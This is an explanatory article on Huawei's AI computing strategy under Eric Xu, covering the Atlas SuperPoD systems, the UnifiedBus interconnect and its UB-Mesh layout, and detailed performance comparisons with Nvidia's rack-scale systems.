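# Eric Xu's supernode strategy: Huawei's Atlas 950 and 960 SuperPoDs and the UnifiedBus interconnect

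## Eric Xu's argument for linking many weaker chips

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs AI chips called Ascend. Its deputy chairman, Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), has argued since 2024 that China can meet its demand for AI computing without the most advanced chip factories. Huawei would link thousands of weaker chips so closely that software can treat them as one computer. The industry calls such a machine a supernode, and Huawei sells its version as the SuperPoD. The chips communicate using a network protocol called UnifiedBus, or Lingqu in Chinese.

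Xu joined Huawei in 1993 and ran its wireless, strategy and product divisions before he became deputy chairman, according to the company's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure*. He is one of the executives who take six-month turns as acting chair. He was acting chair in September 2025, when he set out the current product plans in a speech. He holds the post again from 1 October 2026 to the end of March 2027, succeeding David Wang, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*. At Huawei's 2026 conference, Wang gave a keynote and Xu took questions from journalists.

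### What export controls leave Huawei to work with

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less power per operation, so a designer limited to an older node is at a disadvantage. Huawei has been in that position for years. US sanctions hit its supply chain in the spring of 2019, and in August 2020 the US Commerce Department widened its ban to any firm in the world that relies on American chipmaking technology, according to Caixin Global (2024). US controls also block Nvidia's high-end GPUs, which most AI developers rely on, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies to the most advanced factories, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

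Huawei calls an AI chip such as the Ascend 910C an NPU, or neural processing unit, and it does the job of a GPU in an Nvidia system. The stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor feeds it data quickly. Engineers measure a chip's speed in PFLOPS (a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second) or EFLOPS (a thousand times larger). A speed figure means little without its number format, because a chip can do more operations per second, at lower precision, when each number uses fewer bits. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4.

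Scaling up means adding chips to the group connected by a system's fastest network. Scaling out means connecting many such groups over a second, slower network. Xu made much the same distinction in a September 2025 interview, his first since the 2019 sanctions, according to *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair* (Sun, 2025). In his account, a supernode may fill many cabinets and still work as a single computer. A cluster consists of several supernodes connected by a network and coordinated by software. Huawei calls such a cluster a SuperCluster.

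### The five points

Xu first made the case on 19 September 2024 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference. A year later, on 18 September 2025, Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, restated it as five points, which run roughly as follows:

1. AI can keep advancing only on a sustainable supply of computing power.
2. Mainland China will lag in process nodes for a relatively long time.
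3. Only nodes that China can obtain in practice can provide a sustainable supply.
4. AI has become the main source of demand for computing power, and this demand is changing the structure of computing systems.
5. Huawei's strategy is to create a new computing architecture and to build SuperPoDs and SuperClusters that meet long-term demand.

The January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, challenged the first point. Xu granted in his keynote that DeepSeek had found ways to train models with much less computing power, but said that artificial general intelligence and "physical AI" would still need a massive amount of it. He did not estimate how much. In September 2026 Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, gave figures for model size. He expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to attempt models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two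 years, compared with about 5 trillion at the time.

Xu explains the second point most fully in his 2024 speech, which Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun* translates into English. He said that the United States was unlikely to lift its sanctions on AI chips in the long term, and that Chinese manufacturing would therefore stay behind for quite some time. He was not much more hopeful about the chips in the 2025 interview, where he said that HiSilicon had gone from a generation ahead of others to one or two generations behind, and that there was no telling how far behind it might fall.

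In the third point, "sustainable" means a supply that no foreign government can cut off. Xu put this more bluntly in the 2026 question-and-answer session, recorded in 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026). He said China cannot live with a seller who offers it a chip today and refuses tomorrow, and that making its own chips, even less advanced ones, at least means it has chips. He used the same reasoning to explain why Huawei built its own programming platform, CANN, instead of making Ascend compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, which might one day become unavailable.

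That choice had a drawback, since many engineers already knew Nvidia's tools and did not want to switch. At an Ascend industry summit in Beijing on 5 August 2025, Xu responded to customers' complaints by announcing that Huawei would make its money from AI hardware, open most of CANN's source code, and open its other AI toolkits and its openPangu models in full. The commercial plan fits the technical one because, if Huawei earns its income from hardware, needing several chips where a rival needs one is less of an embarrassment than it first appears, so long as customers will pay for the result.

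Xu's first three points establish that China must rely on older nodes, but not that older nodes can be enough. His fourth point is that linking many chips can make up for the weakness of each one. In 2024 he said that AI needs computing power from the whole system, and that the power of the individual processor matters less than it did. In the 2025 interview he said, "You use five chips? I can use ten." This is possible because AI work is largely parallel. Training a model consists of enormous numbers of similar calculations, many of which can run at the same time on different chips, so two slow chips can in principle replace one fast one. Adding slow chips would not help with a task in which every step must wait for the one before it.

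He conceded in the same conversation that an Ascend chip has "slightly lower" computing power than Nvidia's and uses somewhat more electricity, and he described the approach as using "math to compensate for physics". He said sanctions had forced Huawei to adopt it. In the keynote, he said Huawei began researching UnifiedBus in 2019 because it lacked advanced process nodes. Intel had once let Huawei use its protocols for connecting processors, but a later ban ended that, so Huawei had to redesign everything from the optical parts to the connecting chips.

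By September 2026 Xu was placing even more weight on the network. In 钛媒体's *对话徐直军*, he said that everyone had watched the chips the year before and nobody had paid attention to Lingqu, which was the key. Huawei had by then named the "new computing architecture" of the fifth point Peerium. Its announcement, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), set a larger target of a million processors working as one computer.

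### The argument as a formula

The reasoning comes down to one product:

**useful computing = number of chips × peak per chip × utilisation**

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of a system's theoretical peak performance that goes into useful work on a model. A system with a peak of 100 PFLOPS and a utilisation of 30% does 30 PFLOPS of useful work. Export controls limit the performance of each chip, and Xu proposes to compensate by linking more chips.

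However, the third factor, utilisation, depends on the first, the number of chips. Chips that share a training run must keep exchanging intermediate results, and a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. The more chips there are, the more they have to exchange. 陈 (2026) reported in *一文看懂昇腾超节点* that Huawei's own simulations suggest communication may take up more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips, with utilisation often below 30%. Suppose a Huawei chip has a third of its rival's peak performance. At equal utilisation, Huawei needs three chips for each of the rival's. If Huawei's larger system runs at 30% utilisation and the rival's runs at 40%, it needs four.

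A better network is therefore worth as much as a better chip. Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's telecoms and computing infrastructure business, said in September 2026 that UnifiedBus raises utilisation in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). That would be equivalent to adding 75% more chips at constant utilisation. The figure comes from Huawei, which sells the network, and it applies to very large clusters, so it doesn't directly measure what a single supernode achieves.

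Xu's strategy therefore needs a large supply of chips and a network that keeps utilisation from falling sharply as the system grows. It also needs electricity, which is not in the formula but limits how many chips a site can run. Chips made on older process nodes use more electricity per operation.

### The first example: Atlas 900 A3

Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD in March 2025, before Xu's keynote that year. It links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips through the first version of UnifiedBus. Huawei Cloud rents out computing on these machines under the name CloudMatrix 384, and many outside analyses use that name for the hardware as well. The full system fills 16 racks, of which 12 hold 32 chips each and 4 hold the switches that connect them.

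Xu gave its computing power as up to 300 PFLOPS. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, specify that this is a "dense" BF16 figure, which does not count the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros. They compare it with the dense BF16 peak of about 180 PFLOPS for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs.

| | Atlas 900 A3 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
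|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| Peak computing (BF16) | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 times |
| Peak per chip (BF16) | 0.78 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.31 times |

The Huawei system has 5.3 times as many chips but only 1.7 times the peak performance. Xu's "slightly lower" seems to understate the difference, since each Ascend 910C has less than a third of the peak of a Blackwell GPU, as the last row shows. The gap per chip is somewhat smaller for memory. Patel and colleagues put the Huawei system at 3.6 times the total HBM capacity and 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth, or about two thirds of the capacity and two fifths of the bandwidth per chip. They judged that Huawei was a generation behind in chips and arguably a generation ahead in scaling up, though its system used about four times the power.

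By this formula, the Huawei system, with 1.7 times the peak performance, does more useful work than Nvidia's as long as its utilisation is above 60% of Nvidia's. If the NVL72 ran a model at 40% utilisation, the Atlas 900 A3 would match it at 24%. That is a comfortable margin for a machine of a few hundred chips, if the network is reasonably good.

The comparison is of limited use because it sets one Huawei system against one Nvidia system, and a customer outside China can buy more than one. Five NVL72 racks contain 360 GPUs, slightly fewer than the number of NPUs in the Huawei machine, and their combined peak is 900 PFLOPS, three times the Huawei machine's. But those five racks have no single fast network connecting all 360 GPUs. Huawei's lead is therefore in how much computing it can put inside one scale-up group. This is valuable for models whose parts must exchange data constantly, and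 much less useful for work that divides into separate jobs.

Huawei's advantage in peak computing disappears for a developer who can train in FP8, because the NVL72's peak rises to about 360 PFLOPS in that format. Blackwell GPUs already run FP8 at about twice their BF16 rate, whereas Xu said FP8 support would arrive with the next Ascend generation, the 950.

Xu and his American observers also disagree about why Nvidia did not build such a machine first. Nvidia announced a 256-GPU system in 2022 but never put it into production. Xu said in 2026 that Nvidia could not do it because its fast network hardly reached beyond the rack and the network between racks was too slow. Patel and colleagues blame cost, power consumption and the unreliability of the many optical transceivers that the design required. In both accounts, the connection between racks was the obstacle. But in the second, Nvidia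 gave up a large supernode partly because it was not worth building, and a company with much stronger chips needed one less than Huawei, which had fewer alternatives.

The origin of the Atlas 900 A3's chips is another reason for caution in citing it as evidence for Xu's third point. Patel and colleagues found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the vast majority of the Ascend 910C's silicon, which Huawei obtained through another company despite the sanctions. The machine is good evidence that weaker chips can make a strong system, but it does little to show that Chinese factories can supply them.

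Xu nevertheless reported in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these SuperPoDs for over 20 customers, including internet companies, telecoms operators and manufacturers. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reported that Huawei's count had passed 750 by the World AI Conference of July 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that it passed 1,000 in September 2026, and Xu gave journalists the same figure. All these counts come from Huawei. If 1,000 systems each had the full 384 chips, they would contain 384,000 chips with a combined BF16 peak of 300 EFLOPS, spread over many separate machines. Xu told 界面新闻 and other outlets that Ascend still fell far short of demand in the Chinese market, and that Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could produce.

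## How UnifiedBus connects thousands of chips

In his September 2025 keynote, Xu named two problems Huawei faced in designing SuperPoDs of several thousand chips. One was distance. Copper cables are fast and dependable but can join two cabinets at most, while optical cables reach much further but fail too often. The other was speed. Existing links between chips in different cabinets had about a fifth of the bandwidth a SuperPoD needs. Their latency, the delay before data arrives, was about 3 microseconds at best. Xu called this 24% too slow, which implies a target of about 2.4 microseconds.

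Both problems come from an old division in computing, which an early UnifiedBus engineer describes in the blog post *a story of unified bus* (2025). Inside a server, a "bus" such as PCIe or Nvidia's NVLink lets devices read each other's memory with very little delay, but it connects only a few devices over a short distance. Between servers, a network such as Ethernet connects tens of thousands of machines, but each message takes more processing and more time. UnifiedBus is meant to offer the convenience of a bus at the scale of a network. Processors, memory, storage and switches all use the same protocol, so data does not have to pass through converters. Huawei wants to replace protocols including PCIe, NVLink and TCP/IP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei to open source its UB-Mesh data center-scale interconnect soon*.

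### Making optical links dependable

A brief optical dropout does more harm in a supernode than in an ordinary network. A processor that reads remote memory with an ordinary instruction has to wait for the data, and can lock up if the data never arrives. Liao (2025) warned in *UB-mesh*, his slides for an August chip conference, that a "flicker" of more than 100 milliseconds can make a chip fail. He put the rate at 3.9 flickers a day in a supernode of 512 chips. If the rate grows in proportion to the number of chips, a machine with 8,192 would have about 62 a day, or one every 23 minutes.

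UnifiedBus handles such faults on the link where they occur. In link-level retry, the sending device keeps a copy of recent data until its neighbour confirms receipt, and resends it if the transfer fails. The retry is invisible to the program that requested the data. Liao's design also has backup lanes inside each optical module and a second module that can take over from the first, so the retry can use a different path. Xu said the system detects a fault and switches paths on a scale of 100 nanoseconds, a millionth of the 100 milliseconds that can bring down a chip.

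Xu claimed that these changes make optical links 100 times more reliable and extend their range to over 200 metres. Liao also gives a factor of 100, which would reduce those 62 flickers a day to four or five a week. But neither described the tests behind this figure, and both work for Huawei, which sells the links.

### Keeping track of who is talking to whom

When data crosses several links, the devices at each end must also keep track of the transfer. Such transfers usually use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's processor. An RDMA card keeps a separate record, called a "queue pair", for each combination of local application and remote endpoint. The record tracks what the application has requested and which packets have arrived.

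UnifiedBus splits the record in two. A "Jetty" holds the state of one local application, and a transport channel holds the delivery state for one remote machine. All local applications share the channel to a given machine.

Suppose a server runs 4 applications, and each exchanges data with the same 5 machines. RDMA needs 4 × 5 = 20 records, and UnifiedBus needs 4 + 5 = 9. The records are also smaller. According to Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, a queue pair takes about 512 bytes, a Jetty 20 and a transport channel 56. For N applications and M machines, the memory needed is therefore:

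- **RDMA:** 512 × N × M bytes, or 10,240 bytes in the example
- **UnifiedBus:** 20 × N + 56 × M bytes, or 360 bytes in the example

With 1,024 applications and 1,024 machines, Li puts the totals at about 537 megabytes for RDMA and 110 kilobytes for UnifiedBus, including a shared table of memory regions. A network controller can hold 110 kilobytes in its own fast memory, but 537 megabytes won't fit, so an RDMA card has to keep fetching records from the server's main memory. The saving is largest when every application communicates with every machine, and much smaller for a job whose chips each communicate with only a few others.

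### Reading remote memory directly

Because the records are so small, the network controller can move onto the processor's internal bus. An RDMA card sits behind a PCIe connection, and a 64-byte read crosses that connection four times: the processor alerts the card, the card fetches the request, the card reports completion, and the processor collects the report. Li estimates that these crossings take 1.5 of the read's roughly 2 microseconds, while the cable takes only 0.2. With UnifiedBus, the processor issues an ordinary load instruction, the controller turns it into a single request, and the data arrives in the processor's register. A store instruction writes to remote memory in the same way.

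Large transfers still go through a queue. *A story of unified bus* explains that UnifiedBus can attach an eight-byte notification to the data in these transfers, so the receiver knows the data has arrived without needing a second message.

Li tested the design by writing OpenURMA, an open implementation of the protocol, from Huawei's public specification. Fetching 64 bytes took about 500 nanoseconds, compared with 2,186 for an RDMA design that Li built with the same tools. These times come from simulations of two machines joined by one cable, not from measurements of Huawei's chips. The RDMA model is realistic, since it matches the published latency of an Nvidia network card to within 5%. The test supports Huawei's claim that the protocol removes delay at the two ends, but it does not show how thousands of chips would share a network. OpenURMA is independent of Huawei's code but less independent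 of its ideas, since Li appears to be the engineer who wrote the blog post about the early design.

Xu gave UnifiedBus's latency as 2.1 microseconds but didn't say over what distance or whether it was one way or a round trip. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of optical fibre, so 200 metres adds a microsecond each way. Li's simulated cable has the delay of about 20 metres of fibre. Over 200 metres, the 500-nanosecond fetch would take 2.3 microseconds. Two switches in each direction, at the 150 nanoseconds per hop that Liao gives as the aim, would bring the total to 2.9 microseconds. A round trip of about 3 microseconds across the largest machine would be consistent with Xu's figure if he meant one way or a shorter distance.

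By the same arithmetic, Li's RDMA design would need about 4 microseconds over 200 metres without switches, so UnifiedBus would be 1.7 times as fast instead of 4.4 times.

### The UB-Mesh layout

In the Atlas 900 A3, every chip can send at full speed to any other. One level of switches connects the eight chips in each node and a second level connects the nodes, according to *StrataCL* (2026). Doing the same for 8,192 chips would take a very large number of switches and optical modules. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, therefore propose a cheaper layout, which gives nearby chips far more bandwidth than distant ones:

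1. **Cabinet, 64 chips.** Each of eight boards holds eight chips. A chip has direct wires to the other seven on its board and to seven more, one on each of the other boards. It can reach any chip in the cabinet in at most two steps.
2. **Group, 1,024 chips.** Sixteen cabinets form a four-by-four grid. Each cabinet has direct links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column.
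3. **SuperPoD, 8,192 chips.** Large switches connect eight groups.

This layout suits how developers train large models. Liao and colleagues analysed the traffic of an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters. About 97% of it came from tensor and sequence parallelism, which split a model's layers or a long input among chips that must constantly exchange results. Only 1.3% came from data parallelism, in which copies of the model train on different data and combine what they have learned. Most data therefore travels only a short distance if the chips that share a layer are close together.

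The chips can also forward data for each other, so any two of them are connected by several routes. The sender can write the route into an eight-byte header to avoid a busy or broken link. Each cabinet has a spare 65th chip that takes over when one of the other 64 fails.

The Atlas 950 may not follow this plan exactly. Liao's slides from August 2025 include an 8,192-chip example with no 1,024-chip groups. Optical links connect all 128 of its cabinets to a single layer of 128 large switches. This seems closer to the machine Xu announced a month later. He said all its cabinets would have optical connections, whereas the groups in the earlier paper use electrical cables between cabinets.

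Huawei offers UnifiedBus over Ethernet (UBoE) to connect one SuperPoD to another. It carries UnifiedBus traffic across an Ethernet network, so customers can keep their existing switches. Xu recommended UBoE over RoCE, the standard way of running RDMA over Ethernet, because it has lower latency, is more reliable and needs fewer switches and optical modules, but he gave no figures. The choice should matter less than the network inside the SuperPoD, because a well-organised training job sends mainly data-parallel traffic between SuperPoDs.

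### What Huawei's simulations found

Liao and colleagues compared UB-Mesh with a Clos network, in which layers of switches give every chip the same bandwidth to every other. Their figures for a system of about 8,000 chips were:

| | UB-Mesh | Clos |
|---|---|---|
| Training speed, by model | 93–96% | 100% |
| Network's share of system cost | 20% | 67% |
| Average time between network failures | 98.5 hours | 13.8 hours |
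| Availability | 98.8% | 91.6% |

Overall, they found that UB-Mesh does 2.04 times as much work for the same money. The speeds come from Huawei's simulator, which its engineers checked against prototype hardware. The costs are based on internal prices, and the failure times are based on estimated failure rates for each component. None of the figures comes from a finished SuperPoD in use.

If Huawei built the Atlas 950 with optical links and switches between cabinets, it would keep most of UB-Mesh's saving over a Clos network. Liao and colleagues priced a similar design, with a mesh inside each cabinet and switches outside, at 1.18 times the purchase cost of the full UB-Mesh, compared with 2.46 times for Clos. The hybrid would therefore cost less than half as much as Clos. The gain in reliability is less certain to carry over, because much of it came from replacing optical links with electrical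 cables.

The paper also measures "linearity", the performance per chip in a large system divided by the performance per chip in a small one. Linearity stayed above 95% for systems of up to about 64,000 chips. This would mean that utilisation hardly falls as the system grows, which is what Xu's strategy needs. However, linearity does not show how high utilisation is, because a system that ran at 20% utilisation at both sizes would still score 100%. The result therefore cannot confirm the gain in utilisation that Yang Chaobin claimed for a 100,000-chip cluster.

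### How much bandwidth reaches a distant chip

The research group Epoch AI argues that Huawei's SuperPoD and Nvidia's 72-GPU rack are not directly comparable. Nvidia's rack has a non-blocking network, so all 72 GPUs can send at full speed at the same time, whatever the destinations. Huawei cannot maintain that across 8,192 chips. Its figure of 1 TB/s per chip in each direction is injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and a distant chip may receive data at a much lower rate. Huawei does not publish the bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the system.

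Huawei's design documents allow a rough estimate. In the layout of Liao and colleagues, each chip has 72 lanes (separate data channels), and by default only 16 of them serve other cabinets. That makes 1,024 lanes per cabinet. The six direct links to neighbouring cabinets use 128 lanes each, or 768 in all, which appears to leave 256 for the other groups, or 4 per chip. Liao's later example has 128 switches of 100 terabits per second for 8,192 chips, or about 0.2 TB/s per chip. If the Atlas 950 divides its 1 TB/s in the same proportions, the results are:

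| Layout | Bandwidth per chip to the far side of the SuperPoD | Capacity between two halves, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 1,024 chips (March 2025 paper) | 0.06 TB/s | 0.2 PB/s |
| One layer of switches (August 2025 slides) | 0.2 TB/s | 0.8 PB/s |
| Non-blocking at the full injection rate | 1 TB/s | 4.1 PB/s |

Epoch AI's objection therefore holds. The 16 PB/s that Xu announced for the Atlas 950 is the total injection bandwidth of all the chips, counting both directions. The capacity between two halves of the system would be about 6% or 20% of what a non-blocking network would provide.

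But Nvidia's bandwidth also falls sharply outside the rack, to 0.1 TB/s per chip according to Epoch AI. A Huawei chip would have about twice that bandwidth to a distant chip with the single layer of switches, but only about half of it with groups of 1,024. We therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether the SuperPoD handles long-distance traffic better than separate Nvidia racks do. Huawei could resolve this by publishing the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth.

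An uneven network of this size is not new either. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists Google's TPU v4 pod, which has 4,096 chips, among existing systems of this kind. Each chip in the pod has direct links only to its neighbours.

How much the unevenness slows a job depends on the work. In simulations by Liao and colleagues, doubling the lanes between cabinets from 16 to 32 per chip made training on long inputs only 1.85% faster. This suggests that the unevenness slows training only slightly, even though some of the heaviest traffic has to leave the cabinet. In one of Liao's examples, with inputs of a million tokens (pieces of text), tensor and sequence parallelism together span 2,048 chips, or 32 cabinets. However, the simulation searches for the best way to divide each job among the chips, and customers' software would have to do this nearly as well to get the same result.

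Sparse mixture-of-experts models should be among the workloads least affected. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run, which helps when the chips are weak. The messages are small, so Epoch AI expects the limit to be how quickly a chip can send and receive them, not the links' bandwidth. UnifiedBus's short delays help with this. The network can also send one copy of a token to a distant cabinet and distribute it from there, which saves long-distance bandwidth. A job in which every chip sends large blocks of data to every other chip would be affected most.

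There is still little evidence for these models. The mixture-of-experts models that Liao and colleagues simulated had only 16 and 32 experts, while many newer ones have hundreds. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a way to run DeepSeek's models with their experts spread widely across the CloudMatrix384. But that machine has 384 chips and a non-blocking network, so it avoids the problem Epoch AI raises.

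Congestion could be a particular problem when many chips send data to the same popular expert. Direct loads and stores are fast partly because they skip the transport layer, the part of the protocol that normally controls congestion from end to end. *Debriefing the Open Innovation Platform for UnifiedBus*, Wei's presentation from Huawei's network laboratory, states that larger and more complex networks will need new, lightweight controls for this traffic. Huawei is inviting universities to help design them.

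### An open specification with few known users

Huawei published the specification of UnifiedBus 2.0, the basis for the Atlas 950, on the day of Xu's keynote, and Xu invited other companies to build products with it. The month before, Liao had said that anyone could have the protocol under something "like a free license". He said Huawei might later make it a standard, depending on how many systems the company deployed and what customers wanted, according to TechRadar's *Could this be the next big step forward for AI*.

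At least one of the accompanying documents, Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025), has a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit Huawei. The licence does not cover patents, so a company making UnifiedBus chips would need separate permission for any patents Huawei holds on the technology.

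Huawei released version 2.0.1 of the UnifiedBus specification on 30 May 2026, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)*. The revision sets electrical limits more precisely, clarifies how devices handle errors and map memory addresses, and adds guidance for writing drivers. It also explicitly supports processors and AI chips from other makers. The article reports that more than 30,000 business users in 26 countries have downloaded the specification, but downloads are weak evidence of adoption. It mentions the Chinese chip designers Cambricon and Biren as companies that could benefit, but doesn't say that either has built anything with UnifiedBus.

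Wei describes a public network simulator, a tool that checks protocol designs for errors, and test networks that academics can use remotely. Li's OpenURMA shows that an outsider can build the protocol's main layers from the specification alone. Huawei has opened the driver and software library, but the version of the protocol inside its own chips remains closed.

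## The Atlas 950 and 960: announced figures, Nvidia comparisons and delivery

In the September 2025 keynote, Xu announced two machines that would use UnifiedBus 2.0:

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Atlas 960 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | 15,488 Ascend 960 |
| Peak computing, FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 30 EFLOPS |
| Peak computing, FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 60 EFLOPS |
| Memory (HBM) | 1,152 TB | 4,460 TB |
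| Injection bandwidth, all chips | 16 PB/s | 34 PB/s |
| Cabinets | 160 (128 for computing) | 220 (176 for computing) |
| Floor area | 1,000 m² | 2,200 m² |
| Planned availability | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 |

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor silicon. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. The 950DT has faster memory and suits training and decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer token by token.

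The totals agree with Xu's figures for each chip. In FP8, 8,192 chips at 1 PFLOPS each reach 8.2 EFLOPS, and 15,488 chips at 2 PFLOPS each reach 31 EFLOPS. Xu said the Atlas 960 would have twice the computing power, memory and bandwidth of the Atlas 950, but his figures give nearly four times the computing power and memory, and only twice the bandwidth. Network bandwidth per chip rises only from 2 TB/s to 2.2 TB/s while each chip does twice as much arithmetic, which will make high utilisation harder to reach.

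Xu expected the Atlas 950 to train an unnamed model at 4.91 million tokens per second. That is 17 times the speed of the Atlas 900 A3 from 21 times as many chips, so each new chip would train about a fifth more slowly than an Ascend 910C. The chip itself, rather than the network, may be the cause, because it is slower in BF16. On its product page, Huawei lists 31.1 PFLOPS in BF16 for a cabinet of 64 chips, or 0.49 PFLOPS per chip, compared with 0.78 for the 910C. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shrank each of the chip's two processor dies (pieces of silicon) from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to reduce the share of dies lost to defects. The new chip's gains over the 910C are in FP8, FP4 and link bandwidth.

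Xu also announced two SuperClusters:

| | Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Atlas 960 SuperCluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Over 520,000 | Over 1 million |
| Peak computing, FP8 | 524 EFLOPS | 2,000 EFLOPS |
| Planned availability | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 |

The Atlas 950 SuperCluster consists of 64 SuperPoDs with 8,192 chips each, for a total of 524,288 chips in 10,240 cabinets. Xu did not say how many SuperPoDs the Atlas 960 SuperCluster would have, but it would need at least 65, with 15,488 chips each, to pass a million chips.

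### The comparison with Nvidia's NVL144

Xu expected the Atlas 950 to remain the world's most powerful SuperPoD for several years. He compared it mainly with the NVL144, a rack that Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported Nvidia's figures for the rack, and they reproduce Xu's ratios:

| | Atlas 950 | NVL144 | Xu's ratio | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
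| Chips, as Xu counted them | 8,192 | 144 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Peak computing, FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 1.2 EFLOPS | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Peak computing, FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 3.6 EFLOPS | Not given | 4.4 |
| Memory | 1,152 TB | 75 TB | 15 | 15.4 |
| Link bandwidth | 16.3 PB/s | 0.26 PB/s | 62 | 62.7 |

The FP4 ratio, which Xu left out, is the least favourable to Huawei, because Nvidia's rack runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while Huawei's system runs twice as fast. However, Nvidia's FP4 figure of 3.6 EFLOPS is for inference (running a trained model). Nvidia now lists 2.52 EFLOPS for FP4 training, which would put the ratio at 6.3.

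Xu's memory comparison understated the Atlas 950's advantage. The Nvidia rack's 75 TB consists of 20.7 TB of HBM and 54 TB of slower memory attached to its CPUs, according to an Nvidia datasheet, while the 1,152 TB Xu gave for the Atlas 950 is all HBM. Counting only HBM, the Atlas 950 has 56 times as much. The bandwidth ratio is more doubtful because it compares injection bandwidth, which Huawei's network cannot deliver in full to distant chips.

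The chip count needs the most correction because Xu compared Huawei's packages with Nvidia's dies. Nvidia's "144" counted dies, and each finished Rubin GPU is a package with two of them. The Ascend 950 also has two processor dies, but Xu counted each package as one chip. Nvidia later went back to counting packages and called the rack NVL72, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* explains. It was using that name at the CES trade show in January 2026, according to Glenn Lockwood's hardware notes. Counted by package, Huawei's machine has 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's.

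Xu's ratios also show how much weaker those chips are. The Atlas 950 has 56.8 times as many chips but only 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia die has 56.8 ÷ 6.7 = 8.5 times the computing power of an Ascend 950, and each package about 17 times. In FP4 the figure per package is 25. In BF16, which allows a comparison with the previous generation, a Blackwell GPU has 3.2 times the peak of an Ascend 910C and a Rubin GPU has 8.2 times the peak of an Ascend 950DT, so the gap that Huawei must make up by adding chips has more than doubled.

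### One rack against 160 cabinets

Xu compared a machine of 160 cabinets with a single rack. The argument for this comparison is that each was the largest scale-up domain its maker planned for 2026, and a job too big for that domain has to send some of its traffic over a slower network. For example, training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes 160 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, a common allowance for the weights and the training algorithm's working data. That would fill the HBM of about eight NVL72 racks but only a seventh of the Atlas 950's. The argument is weaker for inference, because at one byte per parameter the same model takes 10 TB and fits in one Nvidia rack, with room left for users' data.

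The comparison is a poor guide to how much computing power a customer gets for the space. Seven NVL72 racks have more FP8 computing power than the whole Atlas 950, and Nvidia has about 25 times as much per cabinet. According to Lockwood, Nvidia's standard block, which it also calls a SuperPOD, has eight racks. It would reach 10 EFLOPS in FP8 and 29 in FP4. The Atlas 950 would still have seven times the HBM and 2.9 times the memory bandwidth, which helps in decode, where a chip often spends more time reading the model from memory than doing arithmetic.

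The Atlas 950's lead is therefore in how much memory and how many chips it connects on one fast network. Xu's comparison on these measures left out Google, whose TPU v4 pod already had 4,096 chips.

### The NVL576 and Colossus

Xu said the Atlas 950 would also be ahead "on all fronts" of the NVL576, which Nvidia then planned for 2027. That was true on paper, though the FP4 lead was very small. TechSpot gives the Nvidia system 5 EFLOPS in FP8, 15 EFLOPS in FP4 and 365 TB of fast memory. The Atlas 950 would have 1.6 times as much FP8 compute, 1.07 times as much FP4 compute and 3.2 times as much memory. The NVL576 planned at that time was a single rack with 576 dies in 144 packages.

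Nvidia has since given the name NVL576 to a different machine. At its GTC conference in March 2026, it presented the NVL576 as a group of racks with optical links, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* that the group has eight racks. If each rack only matched the current NVL72, the group would have 10 EFLOPS in FP8 on one scale-up network, more than a full Atlas 950.

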